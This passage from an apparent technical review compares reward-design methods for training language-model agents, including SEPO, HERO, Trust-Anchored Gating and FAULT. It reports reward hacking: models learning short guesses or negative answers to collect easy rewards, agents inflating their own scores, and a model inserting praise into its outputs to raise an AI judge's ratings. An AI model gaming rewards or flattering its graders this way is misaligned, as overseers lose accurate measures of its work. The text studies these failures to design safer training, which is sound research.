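| Separate normalisation | 0, 0, +0.28, −0.28 | +1.2, +0.8, −1.2, −0.8 | 9% |

Removing the division or discarding same-outcome groups makes the verifier dominant, but it also makes SEPO almost identical to shared reward. A Thinker that contributed nothing to a success would have an advantage of perhaps 0.97 instead of 1, and groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail would again provide almost no training signal. If SEPO has a substantial effect under GRPO, most of it probably comes from those groups, where the agents' scores are unchecked.

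Separate normalisation is a compromise that gives the scores some influence in every group, and their weight controls how much. With four rollouts, a wrong answer can outrank a right one only if the weight on the scores exceeds about 0.7. This limit falls to 0.5 with eight rollouts and 0.35 with sixteen. Separate normalisation also enlarges trivial differences. If the Thinker's weights were 0.500, 0.500, 0.501 and 0.499, the advantages would be the same as in the table, even though such differences are probably noise.

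Liu and colleagues tested the method on rewards that a program can check. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward between −3 and 3 for making the right call and another of 0 or 1 for using the required format. They ran each method five times and averaged the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
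| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues take the 0% as a sign that removing the division makes training unstable. The format reward may instead have been too small relative to the correctness reward, which has six times its range. GRPO's division would have amplified the format reward whenever all the calls in a group were equally good. This amplification is useful when the smaller reward is a reliable format check, but harmful when it is an agent's score for its own work.

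Separate normalisation gave less consistent gains in mathematics, where the second reward was for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, it reached 29.4% accuracy on AIME problems, compared with 23.1% for GRPO. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, it reached 53.1%, compared with 50.2% for GRPO, but GRPO did slightly better on two of the other four test sets.

The same experiments suggest that weighting rewards does not reliably set priorities among them. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7B model's answers ran over the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, whatever its weight. An agent that writes its own scores can raise them with almost no effort, so a low weight may not stop it from maximising them first.

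### Ranking answers within each outcome

*Hybrid Reinforcement* keeps learned scores below the verifier in a different way. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose HERO, which uses scores from a reward model, a separate network trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. HERO first sorts the rollouts of a problem into those the verifier accepted and those it rejected. Within each class, it converts the reward model's score s into a position between 0 and 1:

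position = (s − lowest score in the class) / (highest score in the class − lowest score in the class)

The reward is then

−α + 2α × position, if the verifier rejected the answer

1 − β + 2β × position, if the verifier accepted it

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. For easily verified problems, Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05, so rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. For mixed or hard-to-verify problems, they set both to 0.1.

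Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, which the reward model scores 8 and 3, and rejects two others, which it scores 6 and 1. The rewards are 1.05 and 0.95 for the accepted answers and 0.05 and −0.05 for the rejected ones. The reward model scored one rejected answer above one accepted answer, but the accepted answer still gets the higher reward.

HERO shares SEPO's other two weaknesses. A success gets a reward 1 higher than a failure, and with α and β at 0.05, the reward model can add or subtract 0.05. A way of writing that always scores highest in its class therefore gets the same average reward as one that always scores lowest but succeeds 10 percentage points more often. With α and β at 0.1, that difference in success rate is 20 points. If all the answers are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels α. Four wrong answers with scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0 get advantages of +1.34,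 +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether α is 0.05 or 0.005.

It is unclear whether HERO's training included that division. Tao and colleagues also multiply all the rewards for a problem by a common factor, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. They report that this raised average accuracy on easily verified tests from 60.8% to 62.0%. But GRPO's division would cancel that factor, so either their training left out the division, in which case the cap on the scores still holds, or the gain had some other cause, such as chance.

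Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time and compared HERO with its two components. "Hard" problems are those where a rule-based verifier often can't recognise a correct answer, usually because of the answer's form. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Reward | Trained on easy, tested on easy | Trained on easy, tested on hard | Trained on hard, tested on easy | Trained on hard, tested on hard |
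|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO had the best average in every column, and did so again with a second base model, OctoThinker-8B. Ordinary weighted sums of the two rewards reached only 55.9% to 58.7% on the easy tests, so the separate bands seem to matter. Grading the rejected answers mattered more than grading the accepted ones. This may be partly because the verifier rejected some correct answers, which the reward model can still rank above the wrong ones.

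HERO's scores are much better protected than SEPO's because the reward model is separate from the model in training, its parameters stay fixed, and it was trained to judge mathematics. Late in training, it usually ranked right answers above wrong ones in groups that contained both. Even so, when it was the only reward for hard-to-verify problems, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in about 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from around 75% at step 50 to below 20%. HERO's results therefore support narrow bands for an independent scorer, but they provide little evidence that the same bands would work for scores that agents give themselves.

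### Bonuses that cancel over an attempt

A cap limits how much a bonus can distort training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged, however large the bonus is. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, or state. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state and pays this bonus for moving from one state to the next:

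F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. It is 1 when timing doesn't matter, as in the Thinker and Solver's task.

Suppose the potential is an estimate of the pair's chance of success. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after a good plan from the Thinker and 0.4 after an empty message. The potential must be the same for every finished attempt, so we set it to 0 at the end.

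| | Bonus for the Thinker's step | Bonus for the Solver's step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Empty message | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | −0.5 |

The sum adds and subtracts each intermediate potential once, so the total depends only on the starting potential. Every attempt at the problem therefore gets the same bonus of −0.5, which can't make a less successful approach look better than a more successful one, even if the estimates are badly wrong.

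An ordinary self-score doesn't meet the condition. A Thinker that gives itself 0.9 instead of 0.5 ends the attempt with a larger bonus, because no later step subtracts the difference. SEPO's bonus likewise depends on how the finished attempt was rated, whereas a potential would have to be equal for all finished attempts. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus that depends on the states and action but lacks this form changes the best policy in at least one task. SEPO's bonus may still be harmless in a given task, but its form alone doesn't guarantee that.

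The guarantee also limits how a potential-based bonus can help. Under GRPO, the bonus would have no effect, because it adds the same total to every rollout of a problem. It can help only if the algorithm evaluates each step by the rewards that follow it. In that case, with a verified outcome R, the Thinker's message would receive R − 0.5 in both rows of the table, and the Solver's answer would receive R − 0.8 after the good plan or R − 0.4 after the empty message. Each subtracted number was fixed before the agent acted, so it is a baseline that leaves the average update unchanged, like the solo result in CCPO.

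Rewarding the Thinker only for its own step (+0.3 or −0.1) would give it immediate, specific credit. But its bonuses would no longer cancel, and an error in the potential would change what it learns.

A peer-score could still serve as a safe baseline. The Solver could rate the Thinker's plan before starting its own work, and training could subtract that rating from the Solver's reward. If training also skipped the tokens in which the Solver writes the rating, an inaccurate rating would add noise without favouring any particular answer. However, the Thinker would get no more credit for a good plan than it does under shared reward.

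## Giving extra credit only after verified success

Under a gate, agents receive an auxiliary reward only if the verifier confirms success, whereas a cap limits the size of that reward.

Suppose the auxiliary reward is for answering a mathematics problem in fewer than 200 tokens. The table compares an equally weighted sum of the correctness and length rewards with a gated reward that gives 0.5 for a correct answer and another 0.5 if that answer is short.

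| Correct? | Short? | Sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

The two rules differ only for short wrong answers. The sum gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one, and a model can produce a short wrong answer to any problem. Under the gate, a wrong answer always gets the lowest possible reward, so it can never have a positive advantage. This remains true when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of an advantage but not its sign.

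### Why a sum favours the easier reward

Li, Woo and colleagues, a different group from SEPO's, analysed this failure in October 2026 with a simple model of training. A language model faces one problem and can take a shortcut, work carefully or do something that earns nothing. The shortcut always earns the easy reward, such as the one for brevity, and with probability j it also earns the hard reward for correctness. Careful work earns both rewards with the same probability j. Otherwise it earns the hard reward alone with probability h, and nothing with probability 1 − h. (The paper calls these probabilities η and ρ, but η already stands for SEPO's fusion weight.)

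If the training reward treats the two rewards equally, the shortcut's average reward exceeds that of careful work by

(1 − j) × (1 − h) × (pay for one reward − pay for neither)

Both options earn both rewards equally often, so only the remaining cases matter. There, the shortcut always earns one reward, while careful work sometimes earns none. If j is 0.1 and h is 0.9, careful work solves the problem 91% of the time and the shortcut solves it 10% of the time. Yet the sum in the table gives careful work an average reward of 0.505 and the shortcut 0.55.

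Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update drives the probability of the shortcut to 1 from any starting point, as long as j and h are both below 1. This is not very surprising, since the shortcut earns more reward. In a simulation with the values above, the model started with a 45% chance of careful work and a 5% chance of the shortcut. Careful work became more common at first, but the shortcut later took over, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates. This path is more worrying than the outcome because it shows that a long period of improvement doesn't mean a combined reward is safe.

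Giving the easy reward less weight helps, but how much depends on the algorithm. If training only subtracts the group mean, it favors careful work whenever the easy reward's weight relative to the hard reward's is below h, so a relative weight of 0.1 is safe if h is above 0.1. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes this protection on hard problems because it cancels the weight in groups without a correct answer. In simulations with groups of eight and j = 0, even a relative weight of 0.001 was unsafe once h fell to 0.2.

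### Trust-Anchored Gating

Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), chooses one reward as the anchor and pays the others only when the model earns the anchor. With correctness as the anchor and one auxiliary reward, the training reward is

r = V × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, A is 1 if the answer earns the auxiliary reward and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the extra credit. Setting λ to 1 gives the gated rewards in the table.

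To choose the anchor, TAG trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. It then has each copy write answers and averages the following quantity over all the tokens:

log (probability under the trained copy / probability under the original model)

This average is the copy's drift, and the reward with the smallest drift becomes the anchor. The idea is that shortcuts tend to be text that the original model almost never writes, such as a bare guess with no working. For Qwen3-1.7B, the drift was 3.47 after training on brevity and 0.29 after training on correctness. Correctness had the smaller drift in all eight comparisons, by factors of 2.8 to 23. The result depends on measuring drift on the trained copy's text. On the original model's text, brevity had the smaller drift for Qwen3-4B (0.15 against 0.68), because that text rarely contains the shortcut.

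This procedure could easily choose the wrong anchor if one of the rewards were a self-score. A model that already gives itself full marks half the time can learn to do so every time by changing a few tokens, while learning to solve hard problems may change much more of its output. Drift measures how unusual the new behaviour is, and this model already gives itself generous scores often. When an external verifier exists, developers can make it the anchor.

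A second theorem shows that when training uses correctness as the anchor, the probability of careful work now tends to 1 from any starting point, for every positive λ. The theorem requires that careful work sometimes succeeds (h above 0) and that the two options don't always earn both rewards (j below 1). It otherwise keeps the simple model of one problem, three options, two yes-or-no rewards and no sampling noise.

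The least realistic assumption is that careful work earns both rewards as often as the shortcut does. In the brevity experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the model trained on the equal sum of the two rewards learned to guess, and 11.9% of its answers were both short and correct. The model trained on correctness alone got 31.0% of its answers right, but only 4.3% of its answers were both short and correct. With λ = 1, the gated reward would average 0.177 for the correctness-only model and 0.119 for the guessing model. With λ = 4, the averages would be 0.096 and 0.119, so guessing would earn more, and the guarantee for every positive λ doesn't extend to real answers. The actual run with λ = 4 still did not collapse, because the model learned to write short solutions, and 16.5% of its answers were both short and correct.

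### How the rules compared in training

The main mathematics experiments used two auxiliary rewards, one for answers under 200 tokens and one for negative final answers. The second imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | Qwen3-4B, brevity | Qwen3-4B, negative answer |
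|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Equal sum, separate normalisation | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Paid only if both succeed | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

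With Qwen3-4B and the brevity reward, TAG scored 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the equal sum. The model trained with TAG averaged 175 tokens per answer, 44% fewer than after correctness-only training. The model trained on the sum averaged about nine tokens, enough for little more than a guess. It still scored higher than the untrained model, probably because the 512-token limit cut off many of the untrained model's answers, which averaged 497 tokens.

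Giving credit only when both rewards succeed also denies credit to short wrong answers, but it did badly because it gives no credit to long correct answers. A gate therefore has to give substantial credit for success on the main task alone. As λ becomes very large, TAG turns into the rule that requires both rewards to succeed.

A weight of 0.1 on the auxiliary reward protected Qwen3-4B from the negative-answer shortcut, but not Qwen3-1.7B. Li, Woo and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 with the smaller model. Lower weights only delayed the collapse, and every run ended with nearly all answers negative and 2 to 3% correct. Their theory suggests that without GRPO's division, a small weight would be safe on all but the hardest problems. They did not test this, since all their runs without the division used equal weights.

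Withdrawing the auxiliary reward later did not repair the damage. One rule lowered its weight once more than half the answers earned it, and within about twenty steps the weight reached zero, leaving correctness as the only reward. Qwen3-4B still finished at 0.222 in the run that had used the brevity reward. By the time the weight reached zero, the model had probably stopped writing the longer solutions that training needed to reinforce. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour didn't help much either, because a weak penalty failed to prevent the collapse and a strong one allowed almost no learning.

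The programming experiments rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, or that exited within 3 milliseconds. No correct program exited within 3 milliseconds. The table also includes two Llama models trained on mathematics and again gives pass@4.

| Model | Auxiliary reward | Correctness only | Equal sum | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fast program | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Immediate exit | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.335 |
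| Qwen3-4B | Fast program | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-4B | Immediate exit | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Negative answer | 0.939 | 0.081 | 0.935 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Negative answer | 0.926 | 0.075 | 0.936 |

A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same late takeover as the simulation. With the negative-answer reward, the equal sum kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy per attempt. TAG finished at 71.1%, and correctness-only training finished at 70.8%.

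TAG lowers accuracy somewhat when the goal is brevity. Pass@4 fell by about 3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5 for Qwen3-4B. The loss was larger for the Llama models, which had a target of 128 tokens. Correctness-only training gave both of them 76.6% accuracy per attempt, while TAG gave the smaller one 65.7% and the larger one 62.7%. Some ungated rules came close to TAG's accuracy on the Llama models, so its advantage was much smaller there.

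### What carries over to self- and peer-scores

A program measured all of these auxiliary rewards, and none was a self- or peer-score, so applying the results to agents' ratings is an inference. It is reasonable for the sum, because a generous rating is at least as easy to produce as a short answer. It is weaker for the gate, because a rating can rise while the work stays the same, whereas a brevity reward rises only if the answers get shorter. A gate stops ratings from rewarding wrong answers, but it doesn't make the ratings accurate.

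Giving SEPO's bonus only after a success would even strengthen the incentive to inflate weights. Under SEPO, raising a weight by d changes an agent's reward by an average of 0.2 × d × (2p − 1), where p is the pair's chance of success, because a larger weight lowers the reward after a failure. With the bonus limited to successes, the average change would be 0.2 × d × p, which is never negative. On a problem that the pair solves 10% of the time, raising the weight by 0.2 lowers an agent's average reward by 0.032 under SEPO but would raise it by 0.004 under the success-only rule.

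Agents could also still trade some correctness for higher ratings, though much less on hard problems. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.2, and a failure earns nothing. An approach that succeeds 50% of the time and gets the full bonus with each success averages 0.6, the same as one that succeeds 60% of the time and never gets a bonus. On a problem with a 6% success rate, the bonus could offset a fall to 5%, but nothing lower. If failures could also earn the bonus, agents could average 0.2 on that problem by pleasing their raters and never solving it, more than the 0.06 they would average from correct answers alone.

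Like SEPO's cap, a gate also leaves the ratings in sole control of groups in which every rollout succeeds.

### A search agent whose score rose as its answers got worse

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a longer project in which a summed reward failed. The agent was a four-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching a collection of text. One part of its reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of its answer matched those of the correct answer. Another rewarded answers for using words from the retrieved passages. The reward also included three penalties, for frequent searches, repeated queries and badly formed commands.

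| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 | The training score was rising, and about 26.8% of answers to held-out questions matched exactly |
| 1,000 | The training score had reached about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Training collapsed, and the agent's outputs became too long |
| 1,416 | Training collapsed again after Verma had doubled the length limit |

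The second collapse convinced Verma that the cause was the structure of the reward and not the length limit. The repair was to multiply the other terms by a gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (sum of the other terms)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for an entirely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so a partly correct answer gets part of the extra credit. The multiplier also cancels the penalties when F1 is 0, so a completely failed attempt gets no larger penalty for twenty searches than for one.

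Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but in a later comparison a run without the gate did not collapse either, although it did worse than the gated run. A run on F1 alone collapsed within about 600 steps, with the agent searching far too often, so the extra terms were evidently useful. Verma also found that normalising each reward separately did worse, because it gave correctness no more influence than the other terms. The versions that failed in Li, Woo and colleagues' experiments also gave the rewards equal influence, so neither result rules out separate normalisation with a small weight on the ratings.

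The measurements are less reliable than the timeline suggests. The project's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. Two later evaluations of one checkpoint used 500 questions per dataset, yet their averages were 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma does not resolve this 7.7-point gap, which is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The account is a useful warning from a practitioner, but the controlled comparisons by Li, Woo and colleagues are much stronger evidence for gating.

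### A rule-based anchor against self-praise

Developers can also add a verified score to a judge's score without a gate. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained models to predict what a computer environment would return after an agent's action, such as the output of a terminal command. Another language model rated each prediction on five qualities. The model being trained learned to raise its ratings by inserting praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". This resembles the problem of agents' ratings more closely than a brevity reward does, because the model learned to influence how another language model judged its work.

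For part of the data, a program scored the prediction, so praise could not affect the score. The team also told the judge to grade predictable content by exact match and removed the model's reasoning from the judge's input.

The program's score does little to anchor the reward. The team combined the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of 9 to 1, each on a scale up to 25. If those are the weights in a sum, failing the program's check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and the judge can offset that by raising its average mark by about 0.6 on its five-point scale. With a gate, a failed check would have reduced the reward to zero. The team reports that training was stable, but the restrictions on the judge may well have contributed more to this than the program's score did, especially on data that no program could check.

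### When every rollout fails

A gate gives no guidance when every rollout fails, because all the rewards are then zero. Verma warns that a gate on a very hard task can leave the agent with almost nothing to learn from, and suggests first training it on worked examples, starting with easier tasks, or giving partial credit. The verifier can base partial credit on, for example, the share of a program's tests that pass, which keeps the credit out of the agents' control. But this helps only if some failed rollouts score higher than others.

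SEPO penalizes the agent with the larger weight more heavily. This is one attempt to supply the missing guidance, because it can give failed rollouts different rewards. The ratings then determine the whole update.

Here, even accurate ratings could train the Thinker to write less on problems where the Solver most needs help. Suppose four rollouts fail, and the Thinker writes a real plan in three of them and an empty message in the fourth. If the ratings measure influence, the Thinker's weight might be 0.5 in the first three and 0.1 in the last. Its rewards are then −1.02 for each plan and −0.94 for the empty message. GRPO converts these to advantages of −0.58 and +1.73, so the Thinker learns to favor the empty message. Successful rollouts would train it to write plans if those plans improve the Solver's chances, but the hardest problems produce very few successes.

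## Using self-diagnosis to locate errors and outcomes to weigh them

When every rollout in a group fails, SEPO's update depends entirely on the agents' ratings. FAULT, Zhu and colleagues' method for agents that act over many steps, also uses self-evaluation in such groups, but more narrowly. The agent reports which errors it made and at which steps, and verified outcomes determine how much each type of error counts.

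### From a diagnosis to a penalty

The main experiments use ALFWorld, where the agent earns a reward of 10 if it completes a household task within 30 steps and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model from OpenAI, read 2,880 attempts by a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each error, it wrote a label, the step number and an exact quotation from that step. It then sorted the labels into a fixed list of error types, such as the agent forgetting that it has already searched a place. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to reproduce these diagnoses, and from then on it diagnosed its own attempts without help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

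During training, the model receives the result of each finished attempt, success or failure, and diagnoses the attempt three times. A program accepts a reported error only if its type is on the list of error types and the text it quotes appears word for word in the cited step. The program then calculates an error rate for each type by averaging the number of accepted reports over the three diagnoses and dividing by the number of steps in the attempt.

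A regression then estimates how strongly each error type goes with failure. It compares only attempts at the same task and takes the number of successes as given. The probability that the successes were the attempts that actually succeeded is

exp(sum of β·x over those attempts) / sum of the same expression over every set of attempts of that size

where x lists an attempt's error rates and β contains one coefficient for each error type. Suppose there is one error type with a coefficient of −5, and two attempts at a task have error rates of 0.05 and 0.25. If one of them succeeded, the probability that it was the first is exp(−0.25) / (exp(−0.25) + exp(−1.25)), or 0.73. The regression chooses the coefficients that best fit the actual results, with some adjustments for small samples. The difficulty of the task cancels out because both attempts faced the same task.

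A group in which every attempt failed can't help estimate the coefficients, because its only possible set of successes is the empty one. But coefficients estimated from groups with both successes and failures can still distinguish between the failed attempts.

FAULT calculates a penalty for each error type with a negative coefficient by dividing that coefficient by the most negative one. Error types with positive coefficients get a penalty of zero. With coefficients of −5 and −2, the penalties are 1 and 0.4.

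Suppose an agent has to put a clean cup on a shelf. At step 8 it returns to a cupboard it has already searched, an error with a weight of 1. At step 20 it tries to wash the cup before reaching the sink, an error with a weight of 0.4. It then runs out of steps. If all three diagnoses report both errors, each error has a rate of 1/30. The total penalty is the sum of each error's weight times its rate, multiplied by a penalty strength. With a strength of 30, close to the setting at the start of training, the total is 30 × (1/30 + 0.4/30), or 1.4. FAULT divides this penalty among the cited steps in proportion to their weights.

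The table shows the case where all eight attempts at the task fail with the same total penalty, so the average reward per step after penalties is −0.05.

| Step | Penalty | Reward minus penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, returns to the searched cupboard | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.95 |
| 20, tries to wash the cup too early | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.35 |
| Each of the other 28 steps | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |

A model trained with GRPO would have learned nothing about the task from this group. FAULT discourages the two errors and barely affects the rest of the attempt. The example omits the full method's extra weight on the earliest error and its second comparison, among steps taken in similar situations.

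Dividing by the number of steps stops long attempts from accumulating larger penalties just for being long, but it also lets an agent lower its penalty by adding harmless steps. The same two errors in a 15-step attempt would bring a penalty of 2.8, so padding could halve the penalty. Nothing suggests that the agents learned to do this. FAULT's training attempts averaged 12.0 steps over the last ten updates, compared with 21.7 for GRPO.

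### How FAULT limits the diagnoses

The total penalty for an attempt can't exceed 9, which is 90% of the gap between success and failure, so in the main comparison every step of a successful attempt scores at least 1 and every step of a failed attempt scores at most 0. The cap applied to only 56 of 20,480 training attempts, all of them successful.

With this cap, as with SEPO's, training can still lower the success rate in exchange for a better assessment. Zhu and colleagues print one successful attempt in full, in which a single step received a penalty of 2.11. By the comparison of outcomes alone, that step would need to raise the chance of success by 21 percentage points to do as well as a step without a penalty, which is about twice the worst case under SEPO. However, FAULT reduces the penalty strength to zero by the end of training, so the final updates depend almost entirely on outcomes.

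On ALFWorld and WebShop, an online shopping task, FAULT also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small penalties stay small even when every attempt has the same outcome. It keeps the division on the search questions, where its results were weakest.

Training skips the tokens in which the model writes its diagnoses, so it doesn't directly reward the model for reporting fewer errors. The model therefore has less incentive to misreport than it does in SEPO.

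The last safeguard is to refit the error weights every ten updates, using attempts from the 50 most recent updates. New weights apply only to later attempts, so an attempt's outcome never affects the weights of its own errors. The refits changed the weights considerably. Forgetting that a place had already been searched initially had a weight of zero, but the first refit gave it the largest weight of any error. It appeared in 70% of recent attempts at that point and became 55% less common by the end of training, compared with 34% under GRPO from the same starting checkpoint.

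### A genuine quotation and a wrong diagnosis

The quotation check confirms that the agent did or saw what the diagnosis cites, but not that the cited step was a mistake. In the attempt with the 2.11 penalty, the agent had to put a hot tomato on a side table. It failed three times to heat the tomato, wrongly concluded that it was hot, then examined it and found it cold. This led the agent to heat the tomato properly and complete the task. FAULT put 89% of the penalty on the three failed heating steps, which seems right, but it put 10% on the useful examination. The check is also easy to pass, as it accepted 95.4% of the errors that GPT-5.6 Sol reported.

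The check does nothing about errors that the model misses. Before reinforcement learning, the small model found 56% of the errors that GPT-5.6 Sol had reported, counted by broad family, and 81% of its own reports were correct by the same standard. It placed the main error within two steps of GPT-5.6 Sol's choice 48% of the time, below Zhu and colleagues' target of 60%.

The weights measure how errors are associated with outcomes, which can be misleading. In the initial fit, 12 of the 20 error types had positive coefficients, so more of these errors went with more success after controlling for attempt length and the other errors, even though the errors are unlikely to help. Negative coefficients can mislead as well. An agent that can't find an object eventually runs out of new places to search and revisits old ones until it reaches the step limit. Revisiting would then go with failure even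 if it was mostly a symptom of not finding the object. The refits make this harder to rule out because they no longer control for attempt length.

Sharing one set of weights could also give the agent and the diagnoser the same blind spots. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's diagnoses with GPT-5.6 Sol's at 17 points during training and found no general decline. The share of broad error types that the model found rose from 66% to 71%. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one run and treats GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses as correct. The diagnoser also reads the agent's reasoning, so training could favour reasoning that makes a poor step look sensible, even when it skips the diagnosis tokens.

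### What FAULT improved

On ALFWorld, FAULT got a usable signal from 95% of groups, versus 41% for GRPO and 72% for GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same situation in different rollouts. GiGPO scores quicker successes higher, so it can learn from most groups in which every attempt succeeds, but not from groups in which every attempt fails.

Zhu and colleagues call a signal usable if the gap between the highest and lowest credit in a group exceeds 5% of the average gap in mixed groups. For FAULT, they measured error scores before applying the penalty strength. With the penalties used in training, coverage was 85%. Random scores would also create a gap in nearly every group, so coverage matters only if the penalties fall on the right steps.

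In a test of this, another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, read failed attempts without seeing the penalties and marked the earliest step whose correction it judged most likely to have led to success. Each attempt's steps were then ranked from largest penalty to smallest. A method's score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the marked step, allowing an error of one step, so a perfect method would score 1. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. FAULT's largest penalty fell exactly on the marked step in 82 of 300 attempts, compared with 21 for GiGPO.

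FAULT is clearly better than chance by this measure, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the diagnoser. When Qwen3.8-Max labelled 48 attempts a second time, its second choice was within one step of its first only 75% of the time. A stronger test would be to return to the marked step, change the action and check whether the agent then succeeds.

The next table gives the results for the 4B model. SEED is a related method that trains an agent on written lessons from its own attempts. "Prepared" means training began from the checkpoint that had learned to reproduce GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses.

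| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
| GiGPO | 73.9% | 68.5 | 40.8% |
| GRPO, prepared | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO, prepared | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| SEED | 84.3% | 86.2 | 44.4% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

When both start from the same checkpoint, FAULT beats GiGPO by 10.4 points on ALFWorld, or 14 of the 134 test tasks. But preparatory training on GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses raised GRPO's score by 22.3 points on its own, so it accounts for much of FAULT's lead over ordinary GRPO. The WebShop comparison is less direct because FAULT, unlike the other methods, trained on a score that gives partial credit for similar products. SEED completed more purchases that met every requirement than FAULT did, 74.2% against 71.5%.

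On the search questions, FAULT did worse than both prepared baselines. Zhu and colleagues point out that these attempts have at most four steps, so the outcome already comes soon after any error. The division by the standard deviation may also have contributed. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

The ablations don't isolate the components cleanly, because several versions differ in more than one respect, but they are still informative.

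| Version | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.0% |
| Initial prices throughout, no cap | 89.6% |
| Diagnoser frozen, constant penalty strength | 82.8% |
| Constant penalty strength | 79.1% |
| Earlier design with the same penalty on every step | 77.6% |

Refitting the error weights seems to have mattered little. In the run that kept the initial weights, the agent solved only two fewer tasks than with the full method, even though by the end the ranking of those weights had no relation to the ranking of the refitted ones. Finding the errors may therefore matter more than weighting them accurately.

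Zhu and colleagues interpret the results as favouring a diagnoser that changes along with the agent. But the version with a frozen diagnoser also kept the penalty strength constant, so its closest comparison is the 79.1% run, which it beat by about five tasks. The full method, which fades out the penalty, solved 16 more tasks than the version with a constant penalty. The diagnoses may help most early in training, when few attempts succeed, and hinder learning later.

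### Rerunning the verifier after every turn

Some tasks allow a program to measure progress, which makes self-diagnosis unnecessary. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, train agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A task there counts as complete when the final state of the apps passes a list of checks. ProCredit runs the same checks after every turn. Its progress reward for a turn is

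r = 0.5 × (share of checks passed after the turn − share passed before it)

Suppose an agent has to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and disable two others, Gym and Work. The task has three checks. On its first attempt, the agent only reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. On its second, it gets further but forgets to disable the Work alarm.

| Turn of the second attempt | Checks passed | Progress reward | Progress reward from here on |
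|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the list of alarms | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Moves the wake-up alarm | 1 of 3 | +0.167 | 0.333 |
| Disables Gym | 2 of 3 | +0.167 | 0.167 |
| Declares the task complete | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

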